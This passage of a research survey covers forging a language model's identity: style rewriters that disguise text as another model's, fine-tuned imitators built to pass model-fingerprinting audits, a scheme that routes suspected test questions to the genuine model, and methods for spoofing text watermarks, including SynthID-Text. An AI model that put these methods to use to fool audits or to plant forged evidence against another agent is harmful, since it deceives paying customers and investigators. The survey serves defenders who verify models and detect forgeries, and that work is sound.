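The measures of factual accuracy differ on how much damage the rewriting does. One automatic score rated ForgePrint's rewrites about as faithful to the source document as Planner TST's. A separate language model checked 720 of the news rewrites and passed only 37% of them, but it passed 75% of the larger Gemma model's versions. Combined with the success rates, these pass rates mean that about 26% of the small model's rewrites were both acceptable and attributed to the target, compared with about 40% of the larger model's. A forger who has to keep the facts accurate might therefore do better with the slower method, though nobody has checked the language model's judgments against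 those of human readers.

Faithfulness matters a great deal to a seller whose customers want correct summaries, but less for a delivery note, as long as the parcel reaches the right address.

Cost is unlikely to stop anyone from forging a model's style. The researchers estimate that the open Gemma model can write 1,000 news summaries for $0.38 and that disguising them on a cheap rented graphics card adds about one cent. At list prices, the same work would cost $2.34 to $8.78 with five premium models. But the experiment tested imitations of the companies' cheaper models, so it's unclear whether a small rewriter could imitate the premium ones as well.

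### Adding another suspect

The judges in the main experiment could answer only Gemini, Claude, Grok or GPT. When Yuan and colleagues trained new judges with the open model Gemma as a fifth answer, the success rate of the same news rewrites fell from 70.2% to 41.4%. With Qwen as the fifth answer it fell to 48.0%, and with "human" it hardly changed. Gemma had rewritten the summaries but had not written the originals. Judges given the Qwen option chose it for Gemma's rewrites almost as readily as judges given the Gemma option chose Gemma, so they seem to have learned a style that open models share.

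A shop or customer can easily apply this by including open models among the candidates, even if nobody suspects them. But the attacker can adapt. In a further experiment, Gemma wrote the original summaries, as it might for a dishonest reseller, and the researchers trained the rewriter further on Gemma's summaries. The judges then picked the chosen commercial model in 68.3% of cases, even though Gemma was one of their options.

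The 68.3% and the 41.4% come from summaries by different authors, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the extra training. A second rewriter, based on a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, allows a direct comparison on news:

| Author of the original summaries | Judges' possible answers | Success before extra training | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four commercial models | Those four | 61.1% | 73.5% |
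| Four commercial models | Those four and Gemma | 19.0% | 69.3% |
| Gemma | Those four and Gemma | 14.4% | 66.7% |

The attacker achieved this without ever using a classifier that had Gemma among its labels.

Yuan and colleagues didn't retrain the judges on forged summaries, so the judges never got the same chance to adapt. Retraining helped a great deal when Lugoloobi and colleagues disrupted the timing of browsing agents. It might help here too, because Sun and colleagues still identified 91.4% of responses after a paraphraser had changed the wording. But that paraphraser wasn't trying to imitate anyone. A defender would also need forgeries with known authors before retraining the judges. Yuan and colleagues also tested only summaries. In a longer conversation, or in notes and search terms scattered over a website, the forger would have more habits to copy, but the judges would also find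 the unfamiliar text harder to identify.

### Models that imitate people

Language models do much worse when asked to write like a particular person. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) chose 100 Amazon reviewers, each with a consistent style. They showed six models three reviews by each person and asked for a new one about a different type of product. One prompt only asked the model to learn the style, while the other mentioned sentence rhythm, vocabulary and tone, and told the model not to copy phrases.

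An embedding model trained to place writing by the same person close together measured the distance between texts. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, two by different people were 0.37 apart, and a threshold of 0.265 best separated the two groups. An imitation succeeded if its distance from the target's writing was below that threshold.

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With each prompt, its 200 reviews contained around 700 sentences that matched the examples exactly, even when the prompt forbade copying. The researchers found only 58 such matches when they compared each reviewer's own texts with each other. Copied sentences can produce a false match on a measure of style, but an investigator who has the originals can find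 them with a simple search.

These success rates are far below ForgePrint's, but the two tasks differ. A ForgePrint rewrite only had to look more like the target than like three other models, whereas an imitated review had to be as close to the reviewer's style as another review by the same person. ForgePrint also learned from hundreds of documents and got feedback from a classifier, while the six models had three examples and one attempt. Gupta and Ishihara kept the method simple because they expected most wrongdoers to use simple methods too. They cite experiments by Alperin and colleagues (2025) in which more strategic attacks impersonated human authors up to 78% of the time.

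The difference between the tasks suggests a practical defense. A shop could check whether a text is as close to A's usual writing as A's other texts are, rather than which known model it resembles most. A forgery that resembles A more than any other known model could still fail this check, though nobody has tested ForgePrint this way.

People also find imitation harder than disguise. Yuan and colleagues cite an experiment by Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) in which people could evade authorship classifiers and, to a lesser degree, imitate another writer.

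Five of the six models imitated a reviewer more closely when that person's own reviews were more alike, while an unusual style made no clear difference. If this also holds when the target is a model, the consistency that makes an agent easy to recognize may also make it easier to forge.

The six models' writing styles also remained recognizable when they impersonated people. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier to attribute each review to a human or to one of the six models, and it was right about 87% of the time. It recognized more than 95% of the human reviews but often confused GPT 5.2 with GPT 5.2 Pro. Contractions such as "I've" and "don't" were among the most useful clues. A message forged in someone's name may therefore reveal which model the forger used, unless the forger has also disguised the model's style.

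## Testing a model service with queries, and models trained to pass the test

A customer who pays for a particular model, T, can choose which queries to send the service instead of relying on whatever text the service happens to produce. The customer then has to decide from the replies alone whether T generated them.

The customer also needs genuine replies from T for comparison. Users of shadow APIs often have no official access, so someone else may have to run the test for them. The test must allow for legitimate differences, since a service may add hidden instructions or change the temperature, and both alter the replies without changing the model.

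### A few revealing questions

Asking a model what it is gives unreliable answers. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, found that Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4 and OpenChat 3.5 identified itself as ChatGPT. Such errors usually indicate that a model was trained on another model's output. A service can also instruct its model to give any name. Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025), in *Invisible Traces*, had one language model repeatedly question another to get its name, and this identified the right model only 31.6% of the time.

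A wrong answer can still help identify a model. Phi-3-medium correctly calls itself Phi and Phi-3-mini does not, so the question "Who created you?" separates them. Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions that different models answer differently but that one model answers similarly whatever its hidden instructions. Requests for something dangerous work well, because each model has its own way of refusing and refuses under almost any instructions. Ethical questions and sentences that mix several languages are also useful.

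They built their test, LLMmap, in three steps:

1. They collected about fifty promising questions and searched for a small set that worked well together, ending up with eight.
2. They put the eight questions to 42 models. Each model answered under 75 different combinations of hidden instructions, sampling settings and prompt templates.
3. An embedding model turned each question and reply into numbers, and a small neural network learned to identify the model from all eight pairs.

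LLMmap identified the right model 95.3% of the time, under hidden instructions and templates that weren't in its training data. With only the first three questions, its accuracy was about 90%. The hardest model to identify was Llama 3 70B, which LLMmap often confused with Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it.

Another version of LLMmap produces a signature, which is a list of numbers. Users can add a new model by storing its signature in a database, without retraining the network. When Pasquini and colleagues left a model out of training and then added its signature, LLMmap identified it 81.2% of the time.

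The published signature network did much worse in a later test by other researchers. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to try to trace 22 suspect models to their parent models, and it ranked the right parent first in only five cases. This task is harder than recognizing an unmodified model.

### A classifier on ordinary replies

The customer can instead ask ordinary questions and give the replies to a classifier like the one Sun and colleagues trained. Bhardwaj and Mishra compared a classifier of this kind, based on the language model ModernBERT, with LLMmap on simulated applications. They also combined the two by taking a weighted average of their probabilities for each candidate.

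| Number of replies | Reply classifier | LLMmap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8% | 71.8% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 78.8% | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| 10 | 79.4% | 74.4% | 86.5% |

The combination does better because the two methods make different mistakes. Ordinary questions are also hard for a service to recognize as a test. Pasquini and colleagues retrained LLMmap on sets of 30 randomly chosen everyday requests, such as rewriting a sentence or finding synonyms, and still reached about 90% accuracy.

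### Comparing two piles of replies

Both methods are meant to identify the model, but a customer who was promised T only needs to know whether the replies came from T. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test. The customer sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of T, then checks whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution.

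They measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For one prompt, let *y* and *y*′ be two replies from T, let *z* and *z*′ be two from the service, and let *k* be a measure of how similar two replies are. Then

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

where E means the average over many pairs. The customer then averages the result over all the prompts. Of the similarity measures they tried, the one that needed the fewest replies simply counts the positions at which two replies have the same token or character.

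Suppose two replies from T match at 30% of positions on average, and so do two from the service, but a reply from T and one from the service match at only 20%. The MMD is then 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. If T had generated both sets of replies, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

Chance alone produces small differences, so the customer needs to know how large an MMD is suspicious. To find out, the customer can shuffle the replies between the two piles many times and recalculate the MMD each time. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original MMD. If the customer rejects the service whenever *p* is below 0.05, an honest service will fail about 5% of the time.

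With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test caught every swap among 13 models except those within the Llama family, where it caught about three-quarters. It also detected when a Llama model had been fine-tuned on 1,000 examples more than half the time. This worked even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so fine-tuning a model for one purpose seems to change how it writes for other purposes.

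In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether 31 services from nine companies matched Meta's published weights for four Llama models, and 11 failed. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Those services are old now, and a failure didn't prove fraud, because a company might have compressed the model or implemented a setting differently. The audits were affordable, at no more than a dollar each.

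### Failed tests at unofficial sellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues applied LLMmap to three shadow APIs, testing eight advertised models at each. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. In three more, the closest match was the advertised model, but the replies were unusually far from that model's reference.

To measure how often such results are wrong, they set up six services of their own, three honest and three that secretly used another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. At a false positive rate of 3%, about one of 24 honest services would be expected to fail, so false positives alone are a poor explanation for eleven failures.

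The mismatches LLMmap found between services and their advertised models are more certain than its identifications of the models actually used. Two services sold as GPT-5 were closest to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but their distances from its reference were 20.9 and 23.5, while all eight official models were within about 20 of their own references. The sellers may have been using a model that wasn't in the database.

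### Questions that depend on earlier answers

LLMmap and Model Equality Testing use questions chosen in advance, and a heavily customized service may refuse to answer them or give replies shaped mostly by its hidden instructions. AdaptPrint, the method of Li and colleagues, chooses its questions to suit the service and bases later ones on earlier answers:

1. A helper model writes a question on the service's own subject that calls for a fairly predictable line of reasoning. AdaptPrint puts it to the service and to every candidate model and compares the replies.
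2. It gives each candidate the first part of the service's reply, asks it to continue, and compares the continuation with what the service actually wrote. It does this from three different points in the reply and keeps the best two scores.
3. The helper model writes a follow-up question based on the service's reply. The service and all the candidates see the same earlier exchange before they answer.

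In the second and third steps, AdaptPrint gives the candidates a long passage that the service produced. This passage carries some of the effects of the hidden instructions, so the candidates respond under conditions closer to the service's own. AdaptPrint scores each candidate on how similar its replies are to the service's in meaning and in wording, and picks the one with the highest total.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models under 18 sets of hidden instructions, with 27 candidates to choose from. AdaptPrint was right 80.6% of the time with three starting questions, and between 56% and 66% with one. LLMmap scored 36.6% in the same test, far below its original 95.3%. Model Equality Testing scored 7.5%, but this comparison is rather unfair because Gao and colleagues designed that method to detect any change in the replies, and hidden instructions change them.

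A safety filter also flagged four of LLMmap's eight questions as attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but none of AdaptPrint's 48. The whole procedure cost about four cents per service.

To handle models outside the candidate list, AdaptPrint can leave a model unnamed when the top two scores are close. Li and colleagues didn't test AdaptPrint on a model trained to imitate another. They did test it on two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each under six sampling settings, and it traced them to the original in 8 of 12 cases. But the people who fine-tuned those models weren't trying to hide their origin.

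### Training a small model to pass as a larger one

Zhang, Li and Wang built such imitators with GhostPrint, their method for training a weak model to pass as the strong one a dishonest seller advertises. They assume the seller knows how the test works and what kind of questions it uses, but not the exact questions the customer will ask.

The seller first collects the strong model's replies to questions of that kind and trains the weak model to reproduce them. If the seller can see the strong model's next-token probabilities, it trains the weak model to match those too. It may then build its own copy of the test, have the weak model write several replies to each question, and train the weak model further on the reply that the test scores as most like the strong model's.

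The seller keeps this training inexpensive by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Zhang, Li and Wang prove three results about how much such a correction can achieve. They consider a single layer, which multiplies its input *x* by a matrix. Let *W* be the strong model's matrix, *W*′ the weak model's, and *R* = *W* − *W*′. LoRA adds a matrix of rank at most *r* to *W*′, so it can change the layer's output in at most *r* independent directions.

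- **Full imitation is impossible.** If the rank of *W* exceeds that of *W*′ by more than *r*, the corrected layer still differs from the strong one for some input of length 1, by at least the smallest nonzero singular value of *R*. (The singular values measure how large *R* is in each independent direction.)
- **Narrow questions make imitation easy.** Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … measure how much the inputs produced by the test questions vary in each direction. The best correction brings the average squared error down to at most ‖*R*‖² × (λ*ᵣ*₊₁ + λ*ᵣ*₊₂ + …), where ‖*R*‖ is the largest singular value of *R*. If the inputs vary in only *r* directions, the error is zero.
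- **A weak classifier makes imitation easy.** Suppose the classifier looks at the layer's output only through another matrix, *C*. With the best correction, the largest difference it can see is the (*r* + 1)th singular value of *C*ᵀ*R*. If the rank of *C* is at most *r*, this is zero.

Suppose two layers differ by 3, 2 and 1 in three independent directions, and the seller can correct only one direction. It would remove the difference of 3, leaving a difference of up to 2. But if the test questions involved only one direction, or the classifier used only one, the seller could correct it and pass perfectly.

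These results explain why a narrow test is easier to pass, but they don't predict how often an imitator will succeed. A real model has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, and a small difference in one layer may not change the reply. The classifier also receives finished text rather than a layer's output. The matrices inside an ordinary neural classifier usually have ranks far above the 16 that Zhang, Li and Wang used for their corrections.

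### How often the imitators passed

Zhang, Li and Wang tried GhostPrint on three pairs of models, each pair from one family: Gemma 1.1 (2 billion parameters imitating 7 billion), Qwen2 (1.5 billion imitating 7 billion) and Phi-3 (3.8 billion imitating 14 billion). They used Sun and colleagues' reply classifier, trained to distinguish the small model from the large one. The table gives the share of attempts in which each model passed as the large one.

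| Test | Family | Small model, untuned | Small model with GhostPrint | Genuine large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Gemma | 12% | 95% | 92% |
| LLMmap | Qwen2 | 4% | 76% | 81% |
| LLMmap | Phi-3 | 6% | 80% | 91% |
| Reply classifier | Gemma | 7% | 58% | 99% |
| Reply classifier | Qwen2 | 7% | 71% | 99% |
| Reply classifier | Phi-3 | 29% | 64% | 77% |
| Model Equality Testing | Gemma | 7% | 23% | 100% |
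| Model Equality Testing | Qwen2 | 33% | 40% | 97% |
| Model Equality Testing | Phi-3 | 43% | 60% | 97% |

LLMmap did poorly against the Gemma imitator, which passed slightly more often than the genuine model. These figures are for single questions, whereas Pasquini and colleagues designed LLMmap to combine eight. Still, asking more questions of the same kind may not help much when an imitator passes this often on each one.

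The untuned models already passed Model Equality Testing 7% to 43% of the time, so the pass rates after tuning with GhostPrint overstate its effect. In 30 trials per model, GhostPrint added only five passes for Gemma, two for Qwen2 and five for Phi-3. The test was also very weak because it used ten replies to a single prompt, whereas Gao and colleagues used ten replies to each of 25 prompts.

Zhang, Li and Wang report that the test rejected all the imitators when it used 50 prompts and 20 replies to each. However, they also give an average *p*-value of 0.086 for one Phi-3 imitator, which is too high for a rejection at the 0.05 level. They call 1,000 replies impractical for frequent use. But at the rates Gao and colleagues paid for their most expensive audit, 1,000 replies would cost about five dollars, which is affordable for an occasional check of a service that a business depends on.

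More replies would also help the reply classifier, which judged each one separately. Of 20 ordinary replies, the classifier would attribute nearly all to the large Gemma model if they came from the genuine model, but only about 12 if they came from the imitator. As with the delivery notes, the customer should compare the count with the genuine model's usual score. Phi-3 would be harder to verify, because the classifier recognized the genuine model only 77% of the time. The customer would need around 200 independent replies to keep the chances of rejecting the genuine model and of accepting the imitator both near 2%.

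Each GhostPrint figure in the table is also the best score from six versions of the imitator, and the version that did best on one test often did badly on another. The Gemma version that passed LLMmap 95% of the time passed the reply classifier only 31% of the time. Qwen2 was an exception, as one version came close to the best score on all three tests.

### Imitating a model from another family

Zhang, Li and Wang also trained the small Gemma model to imitate the large Qwen2 model, and the small Qwen2 model to imitate the large Gemma model. The two imitators passed the reply classifier 95% and 97% of the time, but they passed LLMmap 0% and 6% of the time and Model Equality Testing 33% and 7% of the time.

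Zhang, Li and Wang attribute the difficulty to differences in style and vocabulary between families. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reply classifier also relies on style and the imitators nearly always fooled it. A classifier that only has to separate Gemma from Qwen2 may learn a few obvious differences, which the imitator can easily learn too. Telling two sizes of Gemma apart requires subtler clues, which may be harder to copy. LLMmap also had 52 possible answers, so an imitator that stopped resembling Gemma could match a third model instead of Qwen2.

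It is unclear how well these findings apply to current services, because all six models date from 2024 and the largest has 14 billion parameters. Zhang, Li and Wang say they lacked the computing power to test larger ones.

### Ability as evidence of identity

GhostPrint changed how the small models wrote, but it didn't make them noticeably more capable. The table shows their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects.

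| Family | Small model, untuned | Small model with GhostPrint | Genuine large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 37.9% | 38.1% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2 | 55.6% | 55.4% | 70.7% |
| Phi-3 | 70.4% | 69.7% | 78.1% |

A customer who asked about 100 such questions could tell the Gemma imitator from the genuine model with an error rate of around 2% either way. The customer would need fewer questions with school mathematics problems, because the imitator solved 9% of them and the genuine model 50%. The gap on MMLU is narrower for Phi-3, so the customer would need more than 400 questions.

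Ability is useful to measure because a dishonest seller can't easily fake it without giving up the savings. If a seller could cheaply train the small model to answer as well as the large one, the customer would get much of what it paid for.

The audit of shadow APIs by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues includes a case where a service matched a model's style but not its ability. LLMmap matched Gemini 2.5 Flash to the right model at all three unofficial sellers. Yet on questions from a US medical licensing exam, the official service answered 84% correctly and the unofficial ones only about 37%. The researchers couldn't establish why. The sellers may have used a weaker model, or something else in their services may have made the answers worse, but either way customers weren't getting the performance they had paid for.

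But many models have similar abilities, so a good test score doesn't show which model produced it. In the LLMmap test, the model one seller offered as GPT-4o mini most closely matched Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on difficult science questions, it scored 42.9%, almost the same as the official GPT-4o mini's 44.6%. The difference was clearer on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o mini 14.4%, but the set had only 30 problems, so these scores represent about one and four correct answers. Customers can distinguish models more reliably with questions on which the advertised model does much better than its likely substitutes.

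A seller can also cheat by sending suspected test questions to the genuine strong model and everything else to the weak one. Zhang, Li and Wang tried a simple version of this, which passed the LLMmap fingerprinting test 35% to 70% of the time without any fine-tuning. A seller could do the same with published test questions, or train the weak model on the answers, so customers need new questions that look like their normal work.

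Ability tests are less useful against a fraudster who wants to frame another agent, because the fraudster can imitate a weaker agent by having a stronger one make mistakes.

### Secret questions and public audits

Zhang, Li and Wang argue against judging a test on the assumption that its questions are secret or keep changing, which is a natural response to GhostPrint. They say nobody can check an audit unless its method, classifier and questions are public, and they cite Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

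The argument is sound for a regulator or a public league table, but Kerckhoffs's principle still allows a secret key, and the test questions can serve as one. An auditor could publish its method, draw new questions for each audit and release them afterwards, so that others could check the result. A customer who only wants to know whether to keep paying doesn't have to convince anyone else, and can keep its questions private indefinitely.

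However, new questions of a familiar kind aren't enough. GhostPrint passed the tests after training only on similar questions, never the exact ones. The customer has to change the kind of question, and the experiments on this are more encouraging. Zhang, Li and Wang combined several LoRA corrections in one model to pass several tests, and sometimes left one test out of the training.

| Test | Family | Passed when the test was in the training | Passed when it was left out |
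|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Gemma | 86% | 20% |
| LLMmap | Qwen2 | 81% | 20% |
| LLMmap | Phi-3 | 77% | 0% |
| Reply classifier | Gemma | 55% | 13% |
| Reply classifier | Qwen2 | 58% | 56% |
| Reply classifier | Phi-3 | 51% | 28% |

The imitators usually did much worse on a test they hadn't been trained to pass. The main exception was Qwen2 against the reply classifier, perhaps partly because its training for Model Equality Testing used the same collection of everyday questions as the classifier.

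Using several tests together also helps. The Gemma imitator trained on all three tests passed Model Equality Testing only 17% of the time, so it passed all three at most that often. The corresponding limits are 27% for Qwen2 and 53% for Phi-3. A genuine model will also sometimes fail one of the three, so the customer should repeat a failed test before accusing the seller.

Pasquini and colleagues found that changing the questions also works against a service that only hides its model. They built a defense that replaced any reply containing a refusal or the name of a model or company with a randomly chosen model's answer. LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half, but recovered almost completely when they switched to other kinds of questions and retrained the classifier.

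A seller can train another correction for each new test, but only after it learns about the test. A private customer can make that difficult by spreading its questions over weeks of normal use. This also guards against a seller that serves the genuine model until the audit is over, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues couldn't rule out for the services they tested. Model Equality Testing makes it easy to change prompts because it has no classifier to retrain. The customer only has to send the new prompts to both the service and a trusted copy of T, with the same instructions and settings.

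## Forging the watermarks in a model's text

A watermark can be forged even though it relies on a secret, the owner's key. Secret test questions protect a customer because a dishonest seller can't prepare for them, and the key similarly prevents a forger from just listing the model's habits, as ForgePrint did with summaries. But forgers can learn a watermark's patterns from the text that the model gives its ordinary users, and sometimes they can forge the watermark without learning its patterns. If the shop's forty delivery notes carried agent A's watermark, they would look like far better evidence than courteous phrasing, but they wouldn't prove that agent A wrote them.

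### How a green-list watermark works

Before a model picks each token, green-list watermarking software uses the secret key and the last token, or last few tokens, to split the vocabulary into green and red tokens. The split looks random and changes whenever those preceding tokens change. The software then makes the green tokens more likely, and the model picks as usual.

Two settings control the mark. γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green, often 25%. δ is the strength of the mark, which the software adds to the model's raw score for each green token. With δ = 2, the probability of each green token rises by a factor of *e*² ≈ 7.4 relative to the red ones. If the green tokens together had a 25% chance of coming next, they now have a 71% chance. The mark has little effect where only one word fits. A red token with a 99% chance still comes next 93% of the time.

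The detector uses the key to recreate the split at each position and counts the green tokens. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, give the usual score as

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) ÷ √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

where *G* is the number of green tokens and *T* is the length of the text. Text written without the key should contain about γ*T* green tokens, and *z* measures how many standard deviations the actual count lies above that. In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, the detector expects 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If it counts 80, *z* is 30 ÷ 6.1, or about 4.9. Gloaguen and colleagues treat a text as watermarked when *z* exceeds 4, which at this length takes 75 green tokens. By chance alone, fewer than one unmarked text in 100,000 would contain 80.

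This error rate is far lower than that of any behavioral classifier, but it applies only to writers who aren't trying to use green tokens. A high *z* shows that the writer favored green tokens, but not that the writer was the owner's model.

### Estimating the rule from samples

To favor green tokens, a forger needs to know which tokens are green. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed how to estimate this from the watermarked model's answers to ordinary prompts. The forger counts how often each token follows each short combination of earlier tokens, both in those answers and in unmarked text. Suppose "promptly" follows "please deliver" 6% of the time in the watermarked answers and 2% of the time in unmarked text (invented figures). The ratio is 3, so "promptly" is probably green in that position. The forger turns these ratios into scores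 and adds them to the scores its own model gives to possible next tokens. That model can then write on any subject with plenty of green tokens.

Their main target was SelfHash, a version of the green list that other researchers had thought safe from forgery. It splits the vocabulary using the three preceding tokens and the candidate token itself. More than 80% of the forgeries passed as watermarked. The forger did not need access to the detector, and the queries cost less than $50 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024.

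The forger has to guess how many preceding tokens the key uses, and which ones. The method in *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate set of estimates for each possibility and uses the most promising set at every step. With 10,000 marked texts and a detector set to a 1% false positive rate, 36% to 48% of its green-list forgeries passed, compared with 6% to 19% for the older method from the same texts.

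An owner can make counting harder by using more preceding tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, one preceding token gives up to 50,000 different splits, while two give up to 2.5 billion, and the forger sees most combinations rarely or never. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the AUROC for telling forgeries from unmarked text fell from 0.91 with one preceding token to 0.61 with four. But each changed word then disturbs more of the mark, so an honest editor or someone trying to hide the text's origin can erase it more easily.

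A forger can also ask the marked model targeted questions to find out which tokens it favors. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, De-Mark, with 100 forgeries on each of four green-list settings. The detector identified 98% to 100% of the forgeries as watermarked, and none of the unmarked texts. When the forgeries also had to pass a language model's check of the writing, the success rate fell to between 47% and 64%. A forger who only wants to plant incriminating text might not care about the quality of the writing, but clumsy text could make an investigator suspicious.

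In the same test, only 0% to 1% of the forgeries made with the method of Jovanović and colleagues were accepted. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues used a fairly weak mark, with δ = 2. A weaker mark shows up less clearly in the forger's counts. When the green list depended on the three preceding tokens, Gloaguen and colleagues had to raise δ to 4 before this method forged the mark reliably.

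### Training a model to inherit the mark

A forger can train a neural network on watermarked text instead of doing the counting. Sun and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's output picks up its style, and it picks up a watermark in the same way. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) generated 640,000 watermarked passages of 256 tokens each and trained a copy of Llama 2 on them. The trained model then produced watermarked text without the key. It learned the most distorting watermarks very well and subtler ones less well from the same number of samples.

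Gu and colleagues concluded that people should use watermarks only to detect machine-written text, not to blame a particular model for it. At the time, few forgers would have collected 640,000 samples, but later methods need far fewer.

*DITTO*, by An, Park and colleagues (2025), uses 10,000 samples and works in three steps:

1. It trains a small "student" model on the marked text.
2. It compares the student's preferences for each token before and after training, averaged over many passages. Changes that come from the subject of one passage tend to cancel out, which leaves the mark. It does this for the text as a whole and again for each short run of preceding tokens, giving more weight to common runs.
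3. It multiplies the difference by a chosen strength and adds it to the preferences of an untrained model as that model writes.

The second and third steps matter because training gives the student only a weak version of the watermark, which the forger can use these steps to strengthen. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model imitated an 8-billion-parameter one on book reports, the detector accepted 34% of its texts as watermarked after training alone and 70% after the full method.

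The forger's model doesn't have to come from the same family as its target. When small Llama models imitated GPT-OSS or Phi-4, 43% to 55% of the texts passed.

### SynthID-Text

An and colleagues also tried to forge SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark, which matters more in practice because consumer products use it. SynthID-Text chooses each token by a tournament, as *MirrorMark* (2026) describes, instead of raising the probability of green tokens. With three rounds, the software draws eight candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. It pairs them at random, and in each pair the candidate with the higher score from a keyed function advances. The winner of the last round becomes the next token. A detector with the key recomputes the scores, which are higher on average in marked text. Because every candidate comes from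 the model's own probabilities, the watermark can leave the overall mix of words nearly unchanged.

The table shows how many texts passed in An and colleagues' experiments when they set the detector to a nominal false positive rate of 1%. Each range covers two pairs of models.

| Watermark and type of text | Genuine marked text | DITTO's forgeries | Forger's model without the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
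| Green list, book reports | 75–79% | 70–99% | 8–9% |
| Green list, creative writing | 68–82% | 76–93% | 11–14% |
| SynthID-Text, creative writing | 97–98% | 84–89% | 6–15% |
| SynthID-Text, book reports | Not given | 6–13% | 7–9% |

Green-list forgeries passed about as often as genuine text. However, the figures in the last column should be close to 1% and are much higher, so the detector was more lenient than its setting implied, and some of the forgeries would have passed without any imitation. The paper also gives both 76% and 93% for what seems to be the same green-list experiment.

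The SynthID-Text results depend heavily on the type of text. Forged creative writing succeeded at least 84% of the time, but forged book reports passed hardly more often than unmarked ones. An and colleagues based their main SynthID-Text result on creative writing because their earlier results had been most stable there. Zhang and colleagues also used 10,000 samples, but only 4% to 13% of their SynthID-Text forgeries passed. Those forgeries included responses to creative writing prompts from the same collection. Zhang and colleagues estimated the mark by counting, which seems to work badly when a mark barely changes the mix of words.

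A low success rate wouldn't stop a forger who could check each attempt with the detector, which is easy if the owner has made it public. If 13% of attempts passed, the forger would need about eight on average to get one that did, and could throw the rest away.

Both studies ran their own copies of SynthID-Text on open models. They show that outsiders can learn this kind of mark under some conditions, but they don't measure how many forgeries Google's live service would accept. Google's service has its own key and settings, and its detector may be stricter.

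### Learning from a hundred examples

*RLSpoofer*, by Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026), cuts the number of samples to 100. The forger sends 100 unmarked texts to the marked model, asks for a paraphrase of each, and trains a small model on the pairs. The small model learns partly by copying the marked versions and partly by trial and error, with a reward for each token it chooses:

*r* = (1 − *p*ₘₐₓ) × ln(*P*ₘ ÷ *P*ₕ)

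*P*ₘ is the probability that a reference model gives the token after reading the marked paraphrase, and *P*ₕ is the probability after reading the original. *p*ₘₐₓ is the probability of the most likely token given the original. If a word has a probability of 30% given the paraphrase and 10% given the original, and the most likely word has 40%, the reward is 0.6 × ln 3, or about 0.66. If one word were almost certain, as with a date or a price, the reward would be close to zero, so the forger learns to plant the mark where several words would fit. A second reward encourages the forger to keep the meaning.

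Huang and colleagues tested five forger models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on six watermarks. A forgery succeeded only if it passed the detector and stayed close to the original in meaning. For comparison, they trained the same models directly on 10,000 pairs.

| Watermark | RLSpoofer, 100 pairs | Plain training, 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| KGW, the original green list | 52–58% | 36–60% |
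| EWD, a green-list variant | 54–57% | 42–56% |
| SWEET, a green-list variant | 51–55% | 20–50% |
| Unigram, one fixed green list | 50–55% | 14–28% |
| PF, which changes how the model samples | 29–62% | 6–9% |
| PMark, which marks meaning | 30–36% | 20–23% |

On the original green list, the advantage is mainly in the amount of training data, because the larger models did just as well after plain training on 10,000 pairs. The improvement is bigger on Unigram and PF. Requiring rewrites to keep the meaning also lowers the figures. On EWD, 87% of one model's rewrites passed the detector, but only 56.5% passed with the meaning intact.

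The paper's headline figure, 62% on PF, is less reliable than the others. The same 4-billion-parameter forger scored 21% with 50 training pairs, about 61% with 100 and 25% with 200. A forger trained on SWEET's output also passed PF's detector 47% of the time, while one trained on PF almost never passed SWEET's. If the forger had learned PF's own pattern, its score should have risen with more examples, and training on a different watermark shouldn't have helped. It may instead have learned to produce a kind of text that PF's detector accepts too readily. That would still be a weakness in the detector, but it might not carry over to another key. SynthID-Text wasn't among the six watermarks tested.

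If half or more of the forgeries pass, imitators could account for most matches no matter how small the watermark's natural error rate is, as in the earlier example of fraud.

### Editing genuine text

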